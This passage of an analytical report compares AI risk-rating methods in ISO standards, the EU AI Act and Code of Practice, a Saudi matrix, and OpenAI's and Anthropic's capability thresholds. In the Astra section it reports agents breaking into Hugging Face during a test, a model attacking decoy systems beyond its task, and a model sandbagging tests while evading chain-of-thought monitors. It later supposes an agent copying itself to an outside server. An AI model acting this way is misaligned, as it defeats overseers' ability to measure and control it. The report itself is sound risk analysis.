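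Article 9 is stricter about tests, requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For example, the maker of the recruitment software might require that it wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, with a gap of at most one percentage point between men and women. These limits are on ratio scales, and another laboratory could repeat the test. However, the test measures errors on a sample of applications, and the provider must still judge how much harm those errors would do to real applicants.

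European standards bodies are drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, so scoring would not become a legal duty even if the final standard included a risk matrix. Many companies would probably adopt the matrix anyway, since that would be safer than defending their own method.

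### Levels of risk in the ISO standards

ISO 31000 lets users choose their risk analysis technique. It recommends that analysts consider the likelihood of events, the size of the consequences, the effectiveness of existing controls and their own confidence in the results, and it allows both qualitative and quantitative methods. It also warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining techniques to analyze them. A separate standard, IEC 31010, describes dozens of techniques, including the risk matrix.

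ISO/IEC 23894 lets an organisation rate likelihood on a qualitative or quantitative scale, as long as the scale fits the risk criteria it chose at the start. Like ISO 31000, the document is guidance, and a company cannot be certified under it.

Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. To pass an audit, a company must assess the consequences of its AI risks for itself, individuals and societies. It must also assess their realistic likelihood "where applicable", and then determine the level of each risk. ISO's general vocabulary defines a level of risk as a magnitude that combines consequences and likelihood, so the standard requires some kind of combined result. This is the nearest that the international AI standards come to making scoring compulsory. But the result need not be ordinal. A company could state a level as "High",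 as 12 out of 25 or as an expected loss of €40,000 a year.

The words "where applicable" give a company some room to leave out an event's likelihood when it has no basis for estimating it. Leaving it out may be more honest than guessing, but the standard includes no method for comparing a risk that has no likelihood with the others on the list.

Repeated assessments must also be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. An auditor could cite this requirement against a badly designed matrix. If one team in a company rates a chatbot "Low" and another rates it "High", the company will struggle to show that its process is consistent. Validity is harder to audit, because two teams can agree on a rating and both be wrong.

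### The Saudi matrix

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), Saudi Arabia's main authority for data and AI, published a national framework for AI risk in April 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. In July, Arab News ran a state news agency report, *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, in which SDAIA said a matrix linking likelihood with impact would standardise assessments and help organisations compare risks.

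As Gowling WLG describe the method, an assessor rates likelihood on four levels, each with a range of probabilities per year, and impact on four levels from Low to Catastrophic. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score from 1 to 16, and the score determines the risk level. Working out every product gives this grid:

| Likelihood within a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
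|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain (4): 50% or more | 4, Medium | 8, High | 12, High | 16, Catastrophic |
| Likely (3): 10–50% | 3, Medium | 6, Medium | 9, High | 12, High |
| Unlikely (2): 1–10% | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, Medium | 8, High |
| Rare (1): under 1% | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium | 4, Medium |

The likelihood scale is better than most because, unlike the one in NIST's 2002 guide, it has a time period and a range for each level. If an assessor rates an event Unlikely and it happens in four years out of five, anyone can see the rating was wrong. Assessors also have factors to consider, including how widely people use the system, how strong its safeguards are and whether similar problems have happened before.

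Multiplying the scores loses some of this precision. An increase in annual probability from 0.5% to 5% makes an event ten times as likely but only doubles its score. Catastrophic impact covers threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. A threat to public safety with a 0.9% annual chance, or nearly 9% over ten years, scores 4, the same as a low-impact fault that is almost certain to occur. The overall risk level is Catastrophic only if the annual probability is at least 50%, so a threat to public safety with a 40% annual chance is only a High risk. If NIST's rule on catastrophic risks applied to either threat, the developer would have to stop.

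The scores also leave out uncertainty, which is part of SDAIA's own definition of risk. According to Gowling WLG, the framework defines risk by likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how the model will behave, and the uncertainty distinguishes AI risk from ordinary operational risk. But the risk level is calculated as likelihood times impact, so two systems with the same ratings get the same score even if engineers have studied one for years and barely understand the other. An assessor could raise the likelihood rating of the less familiar system, but then readers could not tell whether the higher rating meant greater danger or less knowledge.

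SDAIA's worked example is a government agency that uses a language model to help staff draft internal reports. People check every draft, and the system handles no sensitive information. The assessment identifies eight risks and rates them all Medium. Gowling WLG see this as a demonstration of how a careful process can document a modest tool. The result is similar to the contractors' chatbot assessment for the EDPB, which put eight hazards in a single cell. The agency can't use the levels alone to decide which risk to deal with first, but it could check the scores for more detail, since a Medium risk can score 3, 4 or 6.

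The same score can also mean different risk levels in different countries' grids. A score of 8 is High in the Saudi matrix, but both cells with a product of 8 in the Australian government's grid are Medium. A company that works in both countries would have to rate its system twice.

The framework covers all government and private organisations in the kingdom, but Gowling WLG describes it as a flexible guide rather than a rigid rulebook. The firm expects it to influence future enforcement and liability decisions. That is plausible, although the firm advises clients on this kind of compliance and has an interest in their taking it seriously.

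### The documents compared

| Document | Status | What an organisation assesses | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF (NIST) | Voluntary | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Absent |
| Playbook, Govern 1.3 (NIST) | Voluntary | Impact and likelihood, for a system or its components | Example: multiply or otherwise combine |
| ISO 31000 | Guidance | Likelihood and consequences, among other factors | Absent; any technique |
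| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | Consequences and likelihood of AI risks | Absent; qualitative or quantitative scale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Consequences, and likelihood "where applicable" | Level of risk required; scale and rule open |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law, for high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Absent; tests need thresholds |
| prEN 18228 | European standard in preparation | Risks under Article 9 | Not final |
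| Saudi framework (Gowling WLG) | National guide | Likelihood and impact, four levels each | Part of the method: multiply, 1 to 16 |

### How much came from information security

A similar-looking grid is poor evidence that an AI standard took its risk scoring from information security, because weapons engineers and banks also combine likelihood with severity. Citations, shared wording and shared unusual features are better evidence, and they suggest different origins for different documents.

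ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that descends most clearly from information security. Its risk assessment requirements follow those of ISO/IEC 27001 almost line by line. Both require organizations to assess realistic likelihood, determine levels of risk and produce consistent, valid and comparable results. Some of the similarity comes from the template ISO uses for all its management standards, but that template contains neither a detailed procedure for assessing risk nor a statement of applicability, a document in which a company lists the controls it has chosen and justifies what it has included or left out. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both require this statement, while ISO 9001, the quality standard built on the same template, does not. The main addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and societies.

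ISO/IEC 23894 draws on two earlier standards. It takes the overall order of its clauses from ISO 31000, which is not a security standard. Its steps for identifying and assessing risk, however, closely resemble those in the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the guidance on information-security risk. They include identifying assets, controls and consequences, then assessing consequences and likelihood under separate headings. ISO 31000 has no such sequence.

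NIST's definition of risk also comes from information security, but less directly. NIST cites ISO 31000 for the idea that impacts can be positive or negative. For the pairing of harm with likelihood, it cites Circular A-130, the Office of Management and Budget's 2016 policy on how federal agencies manage information. The circular's definition is almost identical to the one in Revision 1 of Special Publication 800-30, NIST's own 2012 security guide. Both refer to the impacts "that would arise if the circumstance or event occurs", and the AI RMF repeats those words. The definition therefore passed from the guide to the circular and then to the AI RMF. The AI RMF did not adopt the guide's lookup tables, so it has no counterpart to the disputed Table G-5.

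The Playbook gives its multiplication formula under Govern 1.3, where NIST lists four references, none of them a security guide: the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models, a bank regulator's statement of its risk appetite, an article on rating risks across an enterprise, and a study of risk management in federal agencies. For its advice on keeping an inventory of AI systems, NIST also cites an annex to a software verification standard, IEEE 1012, which grades software by consequence and likelihood. These references don't prove where the formula came from, and NIST's 2002 security guide had already multiplied the two ratings. But they make banking and general enterprise risk management at least as likely a source as information security.

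The AI Act's approach to risk appears to come from product safety. Its definition of risk is nearly the same as the one in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which matches the definition in ISO 14971, the international standard on the risks of such devices. The opening of Article 9 also closely follows the medical regulation, and both describe risk management as a "continuous iterative process". ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to have criteria for accepting risks even when they cannot estimate the probability of harm, which is useful for new hazards.

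Gowling WLG reports that SDAIA reviewed leading international frameworks before writing its own, and the parts of the Saudi framework outside the risk matrix clearly borrow from earlier work. Its four general challenges, such as the gap between tests and real use, are all on NIST's list of measurement problems. Its seven risk categories match the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues at MIT released in 2024, and so do its questions about whether a person or the system causes each risk, whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The origin of the matrix is less certain. The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *National Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) was already available as a domestic model, but that doesn't show that SDAIA used it. The four-by-four grid matches neither the three-by-three matrix in NIST's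 2002 guide nor the five-by-five tables in its 2012 revision.

There is conclusive evidence of borrowing from information security outside these official standards. Researchers at Berkeley adapted a severity table from Special Publication 800-30 for their guidance on general-purpose AI.

Organisations that use the standards can also apply security methods to AI themselves. NIST advises them to handle AI risks together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, because it says this will be more integrated and efficient. A company that already scores its security risks on a five-by-five matrix can follow this advice by adding its AI risks to the same matrix. Its AI risks would then have security-style scores, even though the AI RMF doesn't require them.

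NIST's newer AI guidance draws openly on information security. ExecutiveGov describes NIST practices for AI incidents that build on the agency's guide to handling security incidents. In December 2025, NIST also released a draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft gives each of the framework's security outcomes a proposed priority from 1 to 3. These priorities are also ordinal, but they rank the work an organisation should do rather than the hazards it faces.

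## How frontier AI rules and developers grade severe risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules for these models also use ranked levels, but the levels usually rank dangerous capabilities rather than risk. A developer such as OpenAI tests what a model can do and compares the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop. It does not use the older method of rating the likelihood of a catastrophe and looking up the risk in a grid. The EU's rules for frontier models combine the two methods.

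### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with severe risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need the chapter, but they warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

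A company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk it identifies. Measure 3.4 gives it a wide choice of format. The company may use a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution" or another adequate format, and its estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The measure has three examples:

- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
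- a qualitative matrix, such as an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact
- a quantitative matrix, with a range of percentages for the probability and a range of euros for the damage.

A company may therefore express the risk of a catastrophe as a single word. The third example is much more informative. Suppose a company puts the chance of a cyberattack at 1–5% and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion. The expected harm is then between €10 million and €500 million. That range is wide, but a regulator can compare it with another company's range in the same units. Even this example doesn't specify a time period.

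AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over what companies do now. That is fair for the modelling, since a signatory must work out the ways its model could lead to harm. It is too generous for the estimation, which AI Frontiers describes as quantifying probability and severity, because the code also allows estimates in words. But the code requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could eventually use that requirement to reject one-word estimates.

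Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable using measurable tiers of model capability, which it defines for each risk. The company may also factor the model's behavioural tendencies or risk estimates into the tiers. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one that the code singles out, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

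When the company applies the tiers, it must leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

A company must consider its risk estimate when deciding whether to accept a risk, but the code has no rule for how much the estimate should count. For example, a company could rate biological misuse as "unlikely" with "high" impact under Measure 3.4, then accept the risk under Measure 4.1 because the model has not reached the relevant capability tier. The company also chooses its own safety margin, although it must justify that choice to the AI Office and describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

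For each risk with tiers, the code also has the company estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This is a forecast of ability, so it does not directly measure the chance of harm.

### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can identify a plausible way for the capability to cause harm on that scale and can test for the capability. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list because it did not meet these criteria.

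Three areas remain, each with two thresholds. In simplified form, they are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
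| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

For example, to set its High threshold for biological risk, OpenAI starts with a threat scenario in which a person with only basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. It then defines the threshold as the model ability that would make this scenario a serious concern. Experts design automated tests of that ability, including questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold.

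For these tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. It also gives the model the best supporting software available. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

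The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then judges whether the model has reached the threshold. It considers the scores along with the reliability of the tests and any other evidence. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls that make it hard to steal. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for that level. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

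OpenAI considers likelihood in this process but has no scale for rating it. It describes the danger of High biological capability as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Before deploying a model, it also evaluates how likely severe harm would be with the safeguards in place. The advisory group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not state what probability would be low enough.

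### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level.

The evidence included ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material during training, so it built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

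Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that broke out of the protected area and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results are impressive but don't match the threshold exactly. The first of its two alternative conditions refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described detailed results for a browser, part of a browser and an operating system. The second requires new strategies for entire attacks, and people can disagree about what counts as new. OpenAI had to infer from a few difficult targets that Astra could succeed against many. That inference is reasonable and errs on the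 side of caution, but a less cautious company could have argued from the same results that its model was only at High.

Under the 2025 framework, the rating should have led to a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but what happened was less clear-cut. In July, during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was at Critical.

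Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI decided what safeguards at the Critical level had to achieve. The 2025 framework did not specify this, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. A threshold is more useful if the developer has already decided what to do when a model crosses it.

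According to OpenAI's figures on the new safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company also set up decoy targets based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without their usual production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

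OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. This is a problem for capability thresholds because a model that hides an ability may be rated too low. The 2025 framework lists two responses: find a testing method that overcomes the deception, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI notes that it found the weakness mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

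These safeguards do not affect Astra's level, because the level describes what the model can do. By contrast, the risk level of the EDPB's example chatbot fell after the contractors added controls. OpenAI's staff also assess the remaining risk in writing, but the framework has no levels for it. The public therefore knows that OpenAI considered the remaining risk low enough for release, but not how far below the limit it was.

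OpenAI has since added more points at which it makes this judgment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The same model can pass one review and fail the next because it has more access to the outside world at each stage, a difference that a single capability level cannot show.

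### Anthropic's two kinds of rating

Anthropic also links safeguards to capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For chemical and biological weapons it has two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. These are similar to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in the same area. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2.

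Anthropic also rates a model's overall risk in words, and this rating rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5. The rating is closer to a traditional risk score than a CB level is, because it describes risk rather than ability. Like other ordinal ratings, however, it does not show the size of a change. Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but the two labels are equally consistent with a 10% increase and a tenfold one.

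### Frameworks closer to a risk matrix

Some developers have stayed closer to conventional risk management. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, considers both the likelihood and the severity of harm in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025). It assesses them in the context of its customers' uses, which is easier because a bank that uses a model to summarise documents, for example, can look at how often similar software has failed. No such record exists for an engineered pandemic.

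NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) first scores a model from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. A more detailed assessment then covers particular hazards, including how often they could occur and how severe they would be. NVIDIA therefore uses capability as one part of a risk rating, whereas OpenAI uses it as the trigger for safeguards.

The *AI Safety Framework* (2024) from the South Korean company NAVER has a matrix that sorts systems by their purpose and how much they need safety guardrails, rather than by likelihood and severity. The need for guardrails already amounts to a judgment about risk, so the matrix mainly helps the company decide how widely to release a system.

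China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely severe, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. A moderately capable model in a power grid could therefore rank above a more capable one in a video game. The framework accounts for more of a system's circumstances than OpenAI's thresholds do. But because each level combines three factors, a reader who sees only the level cannot tell which factor is the problem.

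### What thresholds solve and what they leave

OpenAI gives mostly practical reasons for its thresholds. In 2025 it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework because they played no part in its decisions. It describes the two that remain as "clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". A team whose model reaches High has to build safeguards before release, whereas a score of 12 out of 25 is not tied to any particular action. OpenAI starts work on the safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a threshold, before making a formal decision.

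Another reason is the lack of past cases. OpenAI says that its experience with earlier models helps with existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Developers can already test whether a model finds software flaws, but they cannot observe how often such a model leads to a disaster until it has been in use for a long time, which would be too late.

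A threshold also avoids multiplying likelihood by severity, which in the Saudi matrix can reduce a catastrophic risk to Medium if it is unlikely enough. Under OpenAI's framework, arguing that an attack is improbable cannot lower Astra's rating from Critical. The advisory group may still consider that argument when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company must have safeguards by then.

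The levels are still ordinal, and the gaps between them are very uneven. OpenAI associates Critical biological capability with weapons that could kill millions of people. It describes High capability in self-improvement as doing no direct harm. That level is an early sign that AI research may be speeding up, and the only safeguard it requires is better security. Two models can both be rated High when one could help a terrorist and the other is a very good programming assistant.

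Developers therefore cannot compare or add levels across areas. They cannot tell from the levels whether a model at High in all three areas is more dangerous than a model at Critical in one. The areas also affect each other. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. The EU code requires companies to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, but like Article 9 of the AI Act, it gives no method for combining them.

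Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a later model with far greater cyber skills than Astra would get the same rating. The EU code partly prevents this by requiring developers to define a tier that the model has not yet reached. A company that used OpenAI's two levels to meet the code would need to add a third for cybersecurity before putting a model like Astra on the European market.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that capability thresholds use ability as a substitute for risk and mostly capture whether a harm is possible. Its likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well their targets are protected. If every hospital in a country fixed its old software, the risk from a model with strong cyber skills would fall, but the model's capability level would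 stay the same. The paper concludes that safeguards are harder to justify and adjust when developers do not tie them to specific harms. US aviation regulators, by contrast, start from a risk limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

The objection is strongest for thresholds not based on a scenario. OpenAI links each threshold to a type of harm and considers the setting when it chooses safeguards. But it would still struggle to show that a safeguard that stops 91.5% of harmful requests is enough, because it has no target for how much harm may remain. Ziosi and colleagues also note that capability thresholds are a poor fit for harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, a hiring tool can discriminate without having any dangerous capability.

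The choice of baseline is also a problem. Many developers now assess marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what already exists. If each company compares its model with a competitor's latest, each model may add little risk while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids it by comparing the model with the tools people had in 2021. But the same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

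Shared thresholds would reduce this pressure, and OpenAI has proposed them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common safety standards that require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is a calculated number rather than a ranked level, so the thresholds would be more precise than "High" and "Critical".

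Precise perplexity figures would still not measure risk, because nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its perplexity falls by a given amount. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

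## Rating the likelihood of hazards with no track record

A developer that uses capability thresholds can postpone estimating likelihood, but many organisations cannot. A company that signs the EU code of practice must estimate a probability for each systemic risk, including harms that have never happened, and anyone who uses the Saudi matrix must pick one of four annual likelihood ranges.

### What a likelihood level rests on

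For accidents, assessors normally start from past frequency. If 1,000 shops ran similar chatbots last year and 50 of them leaked customer records, an assessor can reasonably put the chance that a new shop chatbot will leak records next year at about 5%. This assumes that the new chatbot resembles the old ones and that next year will resemble last year.

Past frequency is a weaker guide to attacks, because attackers choose their targets and timing. In Special Publication 800-30, NIST therefore tells assessors to consider the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. Intent covers what the attacker wants and how much they fear detection. Capability covers skill and resources, and targeting covers how deliberately they have singled out the organisation being assessed. A gang that steals card details from whichever shop has the weakest defences has intent and capability, but does not target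 any particular shop.

A new AI model can make assessors' knowledge of attackers obsolete. If a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, many people become more capable at once, and police files on known groups do not cover people who had the intent but lacked the skill.

### What is missing for a new AI hazard

A few years without an event are weak evidence of how likely it is. If the event has probability p every year, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. Even when p is 63%, there is a 5% chance of three years without the event. By that 5% standard, three years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with all four likelihood levels in the Saudi matrix, which range from under 1% a year to over 50%. Ruling out an annual probability of 1% or more by the same standard would take 299 years without a catastrophe.

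For ordinary products, evidence about how often they fail accumulates faster when many are in use. Three hundred independent chatbots that run for a year without a leak provide about as much evidence as one chatbot that runs for 300 years without one. Pooling evidence this way does not work for a disaster that would affect everyone at once, and it works badly for chatbots that all run on the same underlying model, since one fault could make them all fail together.

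AI systems also change between assessments. Murphy and Matthews (2026) note in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that likelihood estimates from historical data quickly go out of date. In OpenAI's decoy tests, for example, an assessor who assumed that Astra would attack as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have overestimated the danger. With another change of model, an assessor could just as easily underestimate it.

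Testing the new system directly is better than relying on the old one's record, but the results may not carry over to real use. Suppose a diagnostic tool makes no serious errors in 1,000 test cases. By the 5% standard, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 serious errors in a million patients. Even that limit holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the real ones. Murphy and Matthews mention several COVID-19 diagnostic tools that failed in clinical practice after risk assessments had missed basic flaws in their training data. The most capable models may also deliberately do badly in a test, as Astra could.

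Attackers adapt to defences. Murphy and Matthews cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, as a case where the company did not adequately assess how malicious users might manipulate the system. A refusal rate measured before release, such as Astra's 91.5%, also does not account for how attackers will adapt. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers might do better, because they study the refusals and share whatever works, or worse, because the company can suspend their accounts, and the test does not show which.

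### Low probability and unknown probability

An assessor has to rate a hazard's likelihood even when it has no track record. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, writes a probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K is the knowledge behind the estimate. In the conference talk *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven (2019) held that an assessor can always assign a subjective probability but must also convey the strength of K. He considers food safe, for example, if the probabilities of undesirable events are small enough and the knowledge supporting those probabilities is strong enough. By this rule, a rating of "Rare" establishes safety only if the knowledge behind it is strong enough.

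The shop chatbot has a 5% chance of a leak, based on 50 leaks among 1,000 similar systems. For a new kind of AI agent, the assessor has two theories and no data. The annual chance of a serious failure is 0.1% under one theory and 9.9% under the other, and the assessor thinks them equally plausible. The average is also 5%, so both hazards get the same likelihood level, even though only the chatbot's estimate is based on data.

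New evidence changes the two estimates by very different amounts. If another shop's chatbot leaks, the chatbot estimate rises to 5.1%. If the agent fails in its first year, the agent estimate nearly doubles, to 9.8%, because the failure almost rules out the optimistic theory. A first year without a failure would lower it only to 4.7%. A manager who knew this would pay to study the agent before releasing it widely, but would have much less reason to study the chatbot.

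Strong assumptions can also hide weak knowledge. One of Aven's slides shows an event whose probability, given an assumption, is below one in ten million. Suppose the event is an AI agent copying itself to an outside server, and the assumption is that the company's monitoring catches every attempt. If the assumption has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the event would then have a 10% probability, the overall probability is at least one in 10,000, a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong.

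Flage and Aven write in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* that most treatments of uncertainty in the field attach it to the calculated probabilities. This gives readers a number with a vague warning. The alternative is to treat uncertainty as a main component of risk, read each probability as the assessor's degree of belief, and grade the evidence separately. Maritime safety researchers have used Flage and Aven's scheme for grading evidence to decide which parts of a risk model need alternative hypotheses.

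Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare events with catastrophic consequences and large uncertainty. This is compatible with Aven's view that one can always assign a probability, since an assigned probability may still be a poor summary of the analyst's knowledge.

The Saudi score cannot show uncertainty because a single likelihood level records how likely a hazard is but not how strong the knowledge behind that judgment is. The obvious fix is to record both, for example "Unlikely, weak knowledge". This would take almost no extra effort and would help managers see where to look for more evidence. But most unprecedented AI hazards would get the same "weak" grade, so it would do little to rank them against each other.

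### What "unlikely" means to different readers

People also disagree about what the words on a likelihood scale mean. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes a case from 1951 in which his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent took this to mean a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

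Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested such words much more systematically in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns each of its terms a probability range, with "unlikely" meaning at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Members of the public in 24 countries read statements containing these terms and said what probabilities they thought were meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" events to be more probable than the scientists did. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought the answers closer to the official meaning.

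This supports the Saudi ranges over NIST's purely verbal levels for attacks. But ranges only make clear what each level means, and assessors who know that "Unlikely" means 1–10% a year can still have no basis for choosing it.

### Counting observable factors

Murphy and Matthews try to remove much of the guesswork by asking assessors about things they can check. They argue that people who estimate likelihood directly tend to be optimistic, anchor on the first number they hear, and give too much weight to memorable incidents. Employers add to the problem, since a high rating may delay a product. The paper presents the method as a response to US policy that demands objective AI, but the executive order it cites covers ideological bias in what models write, not how companies rate risk.

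The method has 64 factors in seven categories, such as data risks and third-party risks. Some factors concern impact, including how sensitive the data is and how hard it is to correct a mistake. Others concern likelihood, including how good the source data is, how complex the model is and how many security incidents there have been. To rate the likelihood of a bias incident, for instance, a team checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened.

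As a rule of thumb, the rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. In the paper's example, a system that could expose sensitive data has many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. Three factors apply, so the impact is at least 1 + 3 = 4, or High. The team then calculates the score:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

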